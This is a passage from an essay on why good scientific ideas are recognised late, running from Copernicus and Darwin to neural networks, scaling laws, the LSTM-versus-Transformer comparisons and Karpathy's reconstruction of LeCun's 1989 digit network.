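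There were still reasons to prefer Copernicus. In his model, retrograde motion simply happens when the Earth overtakes a slower planet or a faster one overtakes the Earth. The model also implied that Venus shows phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. And it fixed the relative sizes of the orbits, which Ptolemy's system left open. Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun, so its orbit must have a radius of

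$$r = R\,\sin 46^\circ \approx 0.72\,R,$$

where $R$ is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Gingerich calls this linking of the orbits a profound simplification. But Tycho proposed a model in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. The relative positions are the same in both models, so Tycho's had all three advantages.

Stellar parallax could separate them. This is the yearly shift of the stars that Aristarchus's critics had said a moving Earth should cause. For a star at distance $d$, the angle is about $R/d$ radians, where $R$ is the Earth's distance from the Sun. An observer without a telescope can detect a shift of roughly one arcminute, or 1/3,438 of a radian, and so cannot detect it if the stars are more than about 3,400 times as far away as the Sun. The nearest star is about 270,000 times as far away. The critics' test was valid and their observation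 was correct; their only mistake was assuming that the stars were fairly close. Friedrich Bessel made the first successful measurement of the shift in 1838.

By then the question had long been settled. Johannes Kepler had made the Sun-centred model far more accurate in 1609 by replacing its circles with ellipses, and in 1687 Isaac Newton explained the motion of the planets, falling objects and the tides with one law of gravity. Nielsen thinks this unification is part of what made the Sun-centred view convincing. Much of the model's value in 1543 therefore depended on work that Kepler and Newton had not yet done.

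Gingerich, by contrast, sees no particular astronomical reason why nobody could have defended a Sun-centred system centuries earlier. He thinks wider changes in European society prepared the way for Copernicus, helped greatly by printing, which gave him his own copies of astronomical tables and kept his book from being forgotten. If Gingerich is right, part of the delay came from poor communication, and a determined astronomer could have shortened it.

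Astronomers also saw almost at once that Copernicus's mathematics was useful, but took much longer to accept that the Earth moves. Erasmus Reinhold published tables based on Copernicus's models in 1551, eight years after Copernicus's book. Tredwell and Barker describe how historians came to see that many supposed supporters of Copernicus used his models only to calculate positions, and rejected the moving Earth or kept silent about it.

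### Two conclusions for AI

Patel's first conclusion is that large conceptual advances make poor training rewards. The reason is easier to see with some notation. Let $v(i, S)$ be how well idea $i$ performs when scientists already have the set of advances $S$. Today's score uses today's set, $S_0$, but the idea's eventual value depends on a later set, $S_1$. Training on today's score teaches the wrong preference whenever

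$$v(a, S_0) > v(b, S_0) \quad\text{and}\quad v(a, S_1) < v(b, S_1).$$

Running more experiments does not help, because they all measure performance under $S_0$. Prout's idea fits these conditions well. The Copernican model fits them less well, because its early scores were about the same as Ptolemy's, so training on them would have done little to push an AI system toward or away from it.

The argument has a gap, which Patel acknowledges. Physicists and astronomers often chose the better theory long before the decisive test, so they must have been able to see some of its value early. He attributes this to judgement and heuristics that nobody understands well enough to put into words, let alone turn into a training reward. That leaves open whether a model could learn such judgement from people. In the interview Patel raised the possibility of building scientific taste into AI systems. Nielsen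 doubted that this would be enough, because scientists already apply the methods that worked before and get stuck where those methods fail.

Patel also concludes that many research programmes must continue at once, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory, turning 43 arcseconds per century more than predicted. Astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. No rule known in advance would have shown that the same reasoning would work for Uranus but not for Mercury. Patel therefore wants AI scientists with different biases, each stubborn enough to pursue an unpromising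 idea for decades.

Differences in which ideas researchers pursue matter because copies of one model may all choose the same idea. Suppose each of 100 dormant research programmes has an independent 2% chance of succeeding. If 100 agents each pursue a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, compared with 2% if they all pursue the same one.

But patience takes time and money, and Patel offers no rule for when to stop. In the 1990s researchers noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were slightly off their predicted positions, and some hoped for a new theory of gravity. The accepted explanation is that the craft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in another. Nielsen estimates that 99.9% of apparent exceptions turn out to have ordinary explanations like this, and says that selection bias shapes the famous stories. A lab that pursued every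 anomaly for decades would spend most of its money on ones that led to no new theory.

### Ideas that find their use later

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Lotfi and colleagues applied a similar argument to AI research. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose becoming useful for another. For example, bones that once helped early mammals' jaws to work later became part of the middle ear. The same thing happens to ideas and inventions. Engineers developed magnetrons for radar, and microwave ovens later used them to heat food. Bernhard Riemann worked out his curved geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and sixty years later it became part of general relativity.

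An idea can have a second use only if people continue to understand it, teach it and publish on it while it looks uncompetitive. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this less likely, and they call this an "exaptation tax". Benchmarks favour groups with plenty of compute and engineering support, and they steer researchers towards questions where scores can rise a little at a time. Work without a benchmark score gets less funding and fewer publications, so fewer people continue it.

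Joel Lehman, one of the paper's co-authors, had developed a related argument with Kenneth Stanley in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal, so a search that rewards only visible progress will miss them. In a maze, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck in a dead end beside it if the real route first leads away. Lehman and Stanley's earlier method, novelty search, instead rewards behaviour unlike anything tried before. Neural networks may be a parallel case. Their best results were still years away in 1995, so a field that rewarded only lower error rates had little reason to work on them.

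The paper can only draw its examples from ideas that succeeded, such as the network design that biomedical researchers made for outlining shapes in medical images and that others later used to generate pictures. This weakens its case, because it can't name ideas that were lost for lack of support. Lotfi and colleagues compare the problem to conservation biology, where nobody knows which lost species would have proved essential but many people still accept the case for protecting variety. They also cite Hao and colleagues, who analysed 41 million research papers and found that AI tools raise individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of subjects that scientists collectively study. This gives some support to the worry about automated research, though it concerns which subjects people choose and doesn't show that anyone lost a valuable idea.

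They argue for protecting weak ideas because the field wastes only some effort if they are wrong, but may be discarding what it most needs if they are right. They do not estimate either loss, though, and protecting enough weak ideas to catch a few good ones could take a lot of resources. They propose limited periods of support with later checks on the results, which would at least cap the resources used.

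### Whether a neutral test exists

Dotan and Milli argue that researchers often can't agree on a fair test of competing methods, because choosing the test already favours one side. That makes patience more important. They borrow an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos about two early theories of light. Newton's theory concentrated on refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material to another, and Christiaan Huygens's on interference, the way light waves combine. An experiment on refraction would have favoured Newton's theory only for someone who had already decided that refraction was the more important problem.

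In machine learning, the choice of how many training examples to use can likewise decide which model wins, and often does, because deep networks tend to overtake other models only when examples are plentiful. The choice of how much compute to use often has the same effect. PASCAL VOC, the better-established image contest, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. That year's ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories, and organisers ran it alongside PASCAL VOC as a "taster". Dotan and Milli argue that AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet win persuaded many researchers that tests should be rich in data and compute. Deep networks do best under those conditions. Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but none of those wins had a comparable effect.

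Dotan and Milli also describe how researchers excuse a failing method. If a network does badly, its supporters can say that it needs more data or a faster computer, much as Newton's followers could blame an unseen planet. The excuse proved correct for neural networks, but supporters of any failing method could make it, so the excuse alone is no evidence for the method.

The argument is weaker for ImageNet than for methods in general. The vision researchers who resisted neural networks had asked for results on ordinary photographs, so they largely agreed with the neural network researchers on the measure of success. Researchers can also avoid choosing a single dataset size by publishing results for several and showing where the curves cross. They must still decide which dataset sizes matter. In 2005 that meant guessing how many labelled images would exist in 2012, which a fair test could not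 have told them.

### Simultaneous discovery as a diagnostic

Patel's point about independent discoveries also helps in interpreting the historical record. If several people independently discover an idea after a long gap, that suggests a necessary building block had been missing. Neglect is the likelier explanation when someone published the idea early and others ignored it, because the field already had the idea.

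A rough calculation for natural selection, his example, shows why the pattern is informative. Suppose that people hit on an idea at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance that nobody finds it in $T$ years is

$$P = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Charles Darwin had the idea of natural selection by about 1838 but did not publish it at the time, and Alfred Wallace reached it independently in 1858. One discovery every twenty years gives $\lambda = 0.05$ per year. If that rate had applied since Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687, the chance of nobody finding natural selection before 1838 would have been about 1 in 1,900. A rate based on one gap is very uncertain, but the result suggests that something had made the discovery easier. Patel lists Charles Lyell's geology, which Darwin and Wallace both credited, along with fossils of intermediate species, observations from voyages and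 improvements in selective breeding.

A higher rate may simply mean that there were more naturalists in 1838 than in 1687, or that libraries and postal services were better. The diagnostic identifies roughly when discovery became easier, but historians must then work out why.

An early publication date does not by itself show that an idea was neglected. The long indifference to Aristarchus's sun-centred model looks like neglect, but the tools needed to show its worth did not exist. If interest in an idea revived after a new instrument, dataset or theory appeared, its value probably could not have been shown earlier. If nothing had changed except people's interest, neglect is more likely. Lotfi and colleagues trace the mathematical core of backpropagation to a 1970 master's thesis, written in Finnish, on rounding errors in calculations. People could therefore think of the method long before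 networks trained with it could outperform other methods at vision, so we can infer little from its early date about how useful it was at the time.

Some apparent early discoveries are also really different ideas. The Roman poet Lucretius seems to describe natural selection in the first century BC, but Patel found that Lucretius had imagined one period in which all species arose, followed by a single round of elimination. His account had no continuing gradual change and no common ancestor, so the 1,900 years between Lucretius and Darwin were not a delay in recognising the same idea.

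### How far the comparison with astronomy holds

Patel's argument is weaker for machine learning than for astronomy. Dotan and Milli point out that types of model are not theories about the world. A network that labels photographs more accurately is useful whatever people think about why it works, so there is usually less to interpret than there was in the ether experiments. The tests are also much easier to repeat. If Tycho missed an opposition of Mars, when the planet is closest and brightest, he had to wait about two years for the next one. Training AlexNet took less than a week on two graphics cards, and anyone with the images can do it again.

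Repeating experiments at low cost helps most after a missing advance arrives. Nobody can measure $v(i, S_1)$ before $S_1$ exists, but researchers can measure every old idea again each time $S$ grows. Agents could keep thousands of neglected methods in working order and rerun them whenever a new chip or dataset appeared. That would meet much of Patel's demand to keep programmes alive, without anyone having to persist stubbornly for decades. The advantage is smaller for ideas whose value appears only in very large training runs, which remain expensive.

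Reruns could also help estimate how many good ideas were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe innovations that researchers never pursued, and that they cannot tell Sleeping Beauties from work that deserved its obscurity. But researchers could test published ideas by drawing a random sample of forgotten machine learning papers, rerunning the methods with present-day tools and counting how many beat what the field uses now. The count would be too low, since some of those methods may need an advance that nobody has made yet, and it would miss ideas that their inventors dropped before writing them up.

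## Whether small experiments could have shown which methods would win

Agents that rerun old methods whenever hardware improves will find the good ones only if small runs predict the results of runs too large for the agents to do. In 2019 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen offered a third explanation of late recognition, which combines the other two. *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* accepts that researchers neglected neural networks, but argues that they did so because the networks looked useless in every experiment the researchers had enough compute to run.

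### Why general methods look weak when compute is scarce

Gwern drafted the argument for his annual newsletter, *2019 News*, in which he called scaling the theme of the year. He wanted to know why he and almost everyone else had ignored neural networks. He usually trusts trend graphs, but could not remember any of neural network performance that should have convinced him.

His answer starts from the advantage that specialised methods have on small machines. When compute and data are scarce, researchers can always improve their results by building in what they already know, for example by writing rules for finding edges in a picture. A general method has to learn the same things from examples, and it learns them badly when examples and compute are limited. Because it does worse, few people work on it, and nobody finds the techniques that would make it work. Its poor record also makes any forecast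 of what it could do on a bigger machine sound like wishful thinking. The cycle ends when hardware becomes so cheap that someone with one GPU and almost no funding can try many versions and set records.

Gwern adds that existing supercomputers could have produced impressive demonstrations years earlier if researchers had known the right techniques. But finding those techniques would have required many failed runs on the same supercomputers, and nobody would have paid for them. He concludes that neural networks could not have won in the 1970s, and that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s or convolutions in the 1970s would have changed little.

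That conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. If the obstacle was the cost of failed runs, a patient funder could have paid for them. The loop also continued after its cause was gone, since programmable GPUs and ImageNet were both available for about three years before Hinton's group combined them.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, statistical methods that did far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

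Sutton explains why researchers repeat the mistake. Within one project the available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve. Over a slightly longer time computation grows enormously, and the knowledge-based method plateaus. In all his examples the general method won, so they can't show how often a general method stayed bad. The lesson also doesn't help in choosing between two general methods. LSTMs and Transformers both learn from data, for example, and Sutton's essay would not have helped anyone choose between them in 2017.

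### Two curves that cross

A little algebra makes the argument exact. Let $C$ be the compute spent on training and let the loss, $L$, measure a method's errors, so that lower is better. In many experiments loss falls as a power of compute. Suppose a specialised method A and a general method B follow

$$L_A = aC^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_B = bC^{-\beta},$$

with $b > a$ and $\beta > \alpha$. B starts out worse but improves faster. The curves cross where $aC^{-\alpha} = bC^{-\beta}$. Multiplying both sides by $C^{\beta}$ and dividing by $a$ gives $C^{\beta-\alpha} = b/a$, so the crossing point is

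$$C^* = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/(\beta-\alpha)}.$$

If $a = 1$, $\alpha = 0.05$, $b = 2$ and $\beta = 0.10$, then $C^* = 2^{20}$, or about one million units of compute.

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

A researcher with 1,000 units of compute sees A ahead by 0.71 to 1.00 and reasonably chooses it. If available compute doubles every two years, reaching the point where B overtakes A takes ten doublings, or 20 years. That is much longer than any single project, which is Sutton's point, and long enough for researchers to forget B.

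But with little more compute, the same researcher could have noticed that B was improving faster. Between 10 and 1,000 units, A's loss falls by 21% and B's by 37%. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log a - \alpha \log C$, so each method is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its steepness is its exponent. B's line is visibly steeper long before it crosses A's. If each run uses a tenth as much compute as the next one up, all the smaller runs together add only about 11% to the compute used by the largest.

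Estimating where the lines will cross is much harder than seeing which is steeper. If the researcher measured the gap between the exponents as 0.04 instead of 0.05, the predicted crossing would move from one million units to 34 million.

The compute-equivalent gain is the usual way to express one method's advantage over another. It is the number of times less compute the new method needs to match the old one's performance. If the old method uses compute $C$ and the new one needs only $C/f$, the gain is $f$. For the two curves above,

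$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta} = \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1024}.$$

At 1,000 units the gain is 0.03, so B needs about 32 times as much compute as A. At 100 million units the gain is nearly 10, so A needs nearly 10 times as much compute as B. The gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with the compute spent on training. If the two exponents were equal, the power of $C$ would vanish and the gain would be the same at every scale. The lines would then be parallel, and one small experiment would show which method was better and by how much.

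So the value of small experiments depends on whether new methods change the slope or only shift the line.

### When researchers began to plot the curves

Researchers plotted curves of this kind against the amount of data well before deep learning took over. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained several language programs on larger and larger pieces of a billion-word text collection. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists their study among earlier cases where "the curves cross", along with studies from 2007 and 2017. Plots against data are easy to make, because anyone with a dataset can train on a tenth or a hundredth of it.

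In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of each training set, roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the best model at each size, using about 50 years of GPU time in all. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. On very small training sets, however, the models were mostly guessing, and their results did not show how quickly error would fall with more data.

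Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures lowered the error but did not change the exponent. If that held generally, the curves would never cross, and Gwern's trap would not exist for comparisons between neural networks.

Speech recognition supplied a counterexample. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers at Amazon to predict the next stretch of sound, using 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in people's homes. The reducible part of the loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for Transformers. Halving it would take 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a Transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the Transformer to overtake it if the trends continued. In that case, as in the worked example, comparing the two at one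 small size would have led to the wrong choice.

A plot from the 1990s would have been less informative than these because it would have measured neural networks trained without the techniques that Gwern says only many failures could reveal. A badly trained network can have a shallow slope as well as a high loss, which is the problem Patel describes.

### LSTMs against Transformers

The field adopted the Transformer within a few years of its invention in 2017, so its recognition was not long delayed. It is still a useful test case because researchers can train it and its predecessor on the same machines and text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

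The researchers began with ablations, experiments that change one component at a time and measure the effect. The base model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss is the average, over the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200.

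| Component | What it does | Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps signals between layers at a steady size | A newer form placed before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | Turns measured errors into changes of the weights | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
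| Activation function | Transforms each unit's output | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the training steps are over time | Three common schedules | under 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the gains measured separately. Based on the separate tests, reverting four components to the style of 2017 should have reduced the gain by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. The full step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer should have produced a 21.7-fold gain, but it produced a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than in its original car, which would make the modern engine look more valuable than it is. Anyone who tests ideas one at a time in a finished system, as an automated search might, would make the same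 error at any scale.

They then trained each type of network at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and from 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The final experiments together took three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip Nvidia released in 2017. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss, for the part that no model can remove, and fitted power laws to the best results from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards.

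| Network | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | −0.089 | 74.9 |
| Transformer, modern | −0.093 | 86.2 |

Years of later improvements hardly changed the Transformer's slope, which agrees with what Hestness and colleagues had found about better models, but the move from LSTM to Transformer changed the slope a great deal. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, nearly doubling for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

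| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 (extrapolated) |
| Compute typical of 2023 | 352 (extrapolated, for a 2017-style Transformer) |

The 2023 figure refers to a budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At that budget Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times over an LSTM. They attribute 352 times to the Transformer, 3.7 times to a correction in how developers divided compute between model size and data, and about 2.6 times to everything whose gain did not depend on scale. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide credit is by logarithms:

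$$\frac{\ln 352 + \ln 3.7}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88.$$

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain that could be reconstructed. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over a decade.

### What a small test would have shown

These results suggest that small experiments could have shown which methods would win. The modern Transformer beat the LSTM throughout the tested range, and their fitted curves cross only near $10^{13}$ FLOP, about a thousand times below the smallest runs in the fit. Even a 2017-style Transformer matched an LSTM given about six times as much compute, while no single component change helped as much as doubling the compute, so a lab that ranked ideas by small tests would have put the Transformer first.

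The same results also support a pessimistic reading. The small test would have put the Transformer's gain at about eightfold, while the estimate at 2023 scale is in the hundreds. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a transformative method may look modest until someone commits substantial compute, and that some methods may even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Droppo and Elibol's speech models appear to be an example of the second problem. A small experiment on text would therefore have shown that the Transformer was better but missed most of its advantage, and one on speech could have favoured the wrong method.

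Comparing slopes across several scales would have recovered much of what a single comparison missed. The exponents of −0.067 and −0.093 come from models that fit on one GPU, and a researcher who trusted them in 2017 could have calculated that the gap would widen. The changes worth finding are the rare ones that alter the slope. Most changes that researchers test do not, so a single small test is usually enough and plotting results at several scales looks like wasted effort.

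In *The Scaling Hypothesis* Gwern doubts that picking the right architecture mattered so much. He thinks networks like the LSTM would probably also have worked with enough compute, and that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the LSTM's 352-fold handicap in the MIT figures amounts to about four years. This assumes that LSTMs could have used that much compute, which is doubtful, since Gwern notes that they are much harder to spread across many machines.

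Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, adds a reason why such a mistake should correct itself. Scale-dependent gains become harder to overlook as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so finding it would take less research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas are worth pursuing. This matches the end of Gwern's loop. It implies that growth in compute, more than growth in the number of small experiments, determines when people recognise such a method.

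### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a hidden error

Plotting several scales can still mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling curves for Transformer language models and used them to advise developers how to spend a given amount of compute. Training costs roughly

$$C = 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore buy a bigger model or more text, but not both. Kaplan's advice was to put most of any increase into the model, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ as $C^{0.27}$. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, a rule that took the name of their model, Chinchilla.

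With a training budget of $10^{23}$ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives one with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues derived the compute-equivalent gain from switching rules. They took the Chinchilla loss formula as the truth and calculated how much compute a developer who followed Kaplan would have wasted. Evaluating their formula at different scales gives these gains:

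| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 1.5 |
| $10^{18}$ | 1.1 |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.2 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.8 |
| $10^{22}$ | 3.4 |
| $10^{23}$ | 7.3 |

The rules converge within the range that Kaplan's group tested and give different results above it. Around $10^{19}$ FLOP they lead to almost the same model, so no comparison at that scale could have exposed the mistake. At $10^{23}$ FLOP the difference in loss is still only about 0.1, but closing it just by training with more compute would take seven times the compute.

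Kaplan's group had measured at many scales and extrapolated, as the crossing-curve argument recommends. Later researchers traced the error to three details. The models were small, the parameter count left out the embedding table (which turns each token into numbers and makes up a large share of a small model), and the warm-up, the opening phase in which the size of training steps gradually increases, had a fixed length regardless of run length. Each detail distorts short or small runs more than large ones, so together they skewed the measured slope.

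The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already visible at small scale and grew steadily, so a small experiment could at least suggest the better method. Chinchilla's advantage was not visible at small scale, so a developer had to train larger models or find the flaws in the small ones.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The MIT figures for 2017 and 2023 depend on extrapolation. The 2023 budget is at least ten thousand times larger than the biggest runs in the experiments, so a small error in slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured point fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The two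 scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in these tests, so the 88% share is more reliable than the 3,360-fold gain.

Exponents also differ a lot between studies. The Transformer exponent was 0.093 in the MIT experiments, in line with the 0.092 to 0.106 from one careful replication, but Hoffmann's group reported 0.154 using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. The difference between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents, so an exponent is informative only when compared with another measured in the same setup.

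The comparison may be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for every type of network and checked that one LSTM layer did better than two, but they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and similar effort might have produced a steeper LSTM curve. Similarly, people long thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Lotfi and colleagues describe this advantage of established methods.

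The experiments also did not fully recreate the conditions of 2017. The LSTM's design and most of its settings followed good practice of that year, but its training text, tokeniser and ratio of data to parameters came from later work. Dropout, the standard safeguard against overfitting, raised the LSTM's loss on this large body of text from 5.9 to 6.5, so a researcher in 2017 who followed the recommended recipe would have got a different curve.

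The division between scale-dependent and other gains is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a fixed twofold gain to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Forethought cites studies that estimate a gain of 7 times at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20 times at $10^{20}$, growing with compute in both. These estimates differ widely, but if either is right, the 88% is too low. Forethought also cites evidence of the opposite pattern. Filtering training text for quality helps small runs, but the benefit shrinks with scale until it is better not to filter, so a small test would favour a method that harms a large run.

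Data may have mattered more than either paper suggests. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, at budgets of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Adding a 12-fold data gain to the MIT total would cut the share of the two scale-dependent changes from 88% to about 68%, but this is only a rough guide because the two studies used different measures.

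Patel and Han's own results show that small tests are hard to interpret. The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, did worse than the much smaller collection used for GPT-2, though they expect the Pile to do better at larger scales. A model recipe from 2022 beat the GPT-2 recipe at four of their budgets but lost at the largest, perhaps because of noise. They also argue that many improvements to models mattered because they kept very large runs from breaking down. Those failures don't occur in small runs, so small runs cannot show the value of preventing them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data or from a few changes whose effects depend on scale. By its calculation, relaxing some of the standard assumptions changes some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

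Even a perfect forecast of loss would not have shown what abilities a lower loss would bring. OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, four months after Kaplan's group published its curves, and the model's loss fell roughly where the curves predicted. Gwern had expected the curves to start bending before 100 billion parameters. The larger surprise was that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. It also wrote with a humour and creativity that, in Gwern's view, nobody would have expected from its scores on standard language benchmarks. He knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, where such a leap would come.

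## Whether old ideas would have worked on the hardware of their time

Plots of loss against compute compare methods on modern chips, so they are weak evidence of what a researcher could have achieved on a 1989 workstation. A hindsight reconstruction comes closer, because any improvement made at the old size and with the old data was possible at the time for anyone who knew what to do.

### A 1989 network with modern training

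Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network for a 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. LeCun's group at Bell Labs had trained the original to read postal codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 grey images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the images and lasted three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did the same training in about 90 seconds without using its graphics chip.

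He could not copy the original exactly. He believes the original images are lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. He also had to guess how some of the layers connected, which LeCun's group had declined to explain, and how large the starting weights were. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, against 102 for the original.

Karpathy then changed the training step by step, keeping the network the same size. He replaced the old measure of error with cross-entropy, which treats the ten outputs as probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right digit. He switched to AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. He shifted the images by up to one pixel in each direction to give the network more varied examples. Finally, he added dropout, which switches off random units during training, and replaced the S-shaped function tanh in each unit with ReLU, which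 outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged.

| Version | Errors in 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's group, 1989 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rebuild | 82 | 4.09% |
| Then cross-entropy | 87 | 4.38% |
| Then AdamW | 72 | 3.59% |
| Then shifted images | 43 | 2.19% |
| Then dropout and ReLU | 32 | 1.59% |
| Plain rebuild, seven times as many images | 54 | 2.74% |
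| All the changes, seven times as many images | 24 | 1.25% |

In Karpathy's reproduction of LeCun's 1989 digit-recognition network, modern methods removed 50 of the 82 errors, about 60%, without new labels or a larger network. Shifting the images accounted for 29 of the 50. The final version needed 80 passes through the training data instead of 23. Karpathy estimates that this would have increased the training time in 1989 from three days to almost twelve, and LeCun's group could have trained for that long.

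The smaller changes in the error count are weak evidence. When a network makes about 80 errors, luck in the choice of test images would move the count by about nine, roughly the square root of 80. The rise from 82 to 87 is therefore within the noise, and the fall from 32 to 24 could be partly luck. Karpathy also reports errors only for the training and test images, so he probably used the test images to guide his choices, which would make the final error count slightly too low. Neither problem is big enough to explain the fall from 82 to 32.

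More data also helped, though less than better methods did. With seven times as many images, the plain rebuild made 54 errors instead of 82. If the two gains had been independent, combining them would have left about 21 errors ($82 \times 0.39 \times 0.66$), but it left 24. A slight overlap is to be expected, since shifted images and dropout also get more out of a few examples.

Karpathy calls extra data an effective way to improve the 1989 system. He notes the cost of labelling, and that the finished network would have read each digit as fast as before. Training would have been much slower. He ran 100 passes through 50,000 images, which is 5 million presentations, or 30 times the original number. That run would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation, so a lab that had the images in 1989 would still have been short of compute.

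Karpathy did not train a larger version of the 1989 convolutional network he rebuilt, so his work gives no error rate for one. He tried weight normalisation, another modern technique, with no substantial gain, and a miniature Transformer for images, which could not match the convolutional network. He concluded that further gains would need a bigger network, and that a time traveller in 1989 would eventually have got stuck without a bigger computer.

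LeCun's group had reached the same view about its own later work. According to its paper on LeNet-5, a 1998 network with 60,000 weights, such a network would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed in 1989, and "was therefore not even considered." A commenter quoted this sentence in an online argument, replying to another commenter, rahen, who blamed the delay on the field's way of thinking and its datasets and denied that compute was the limit.

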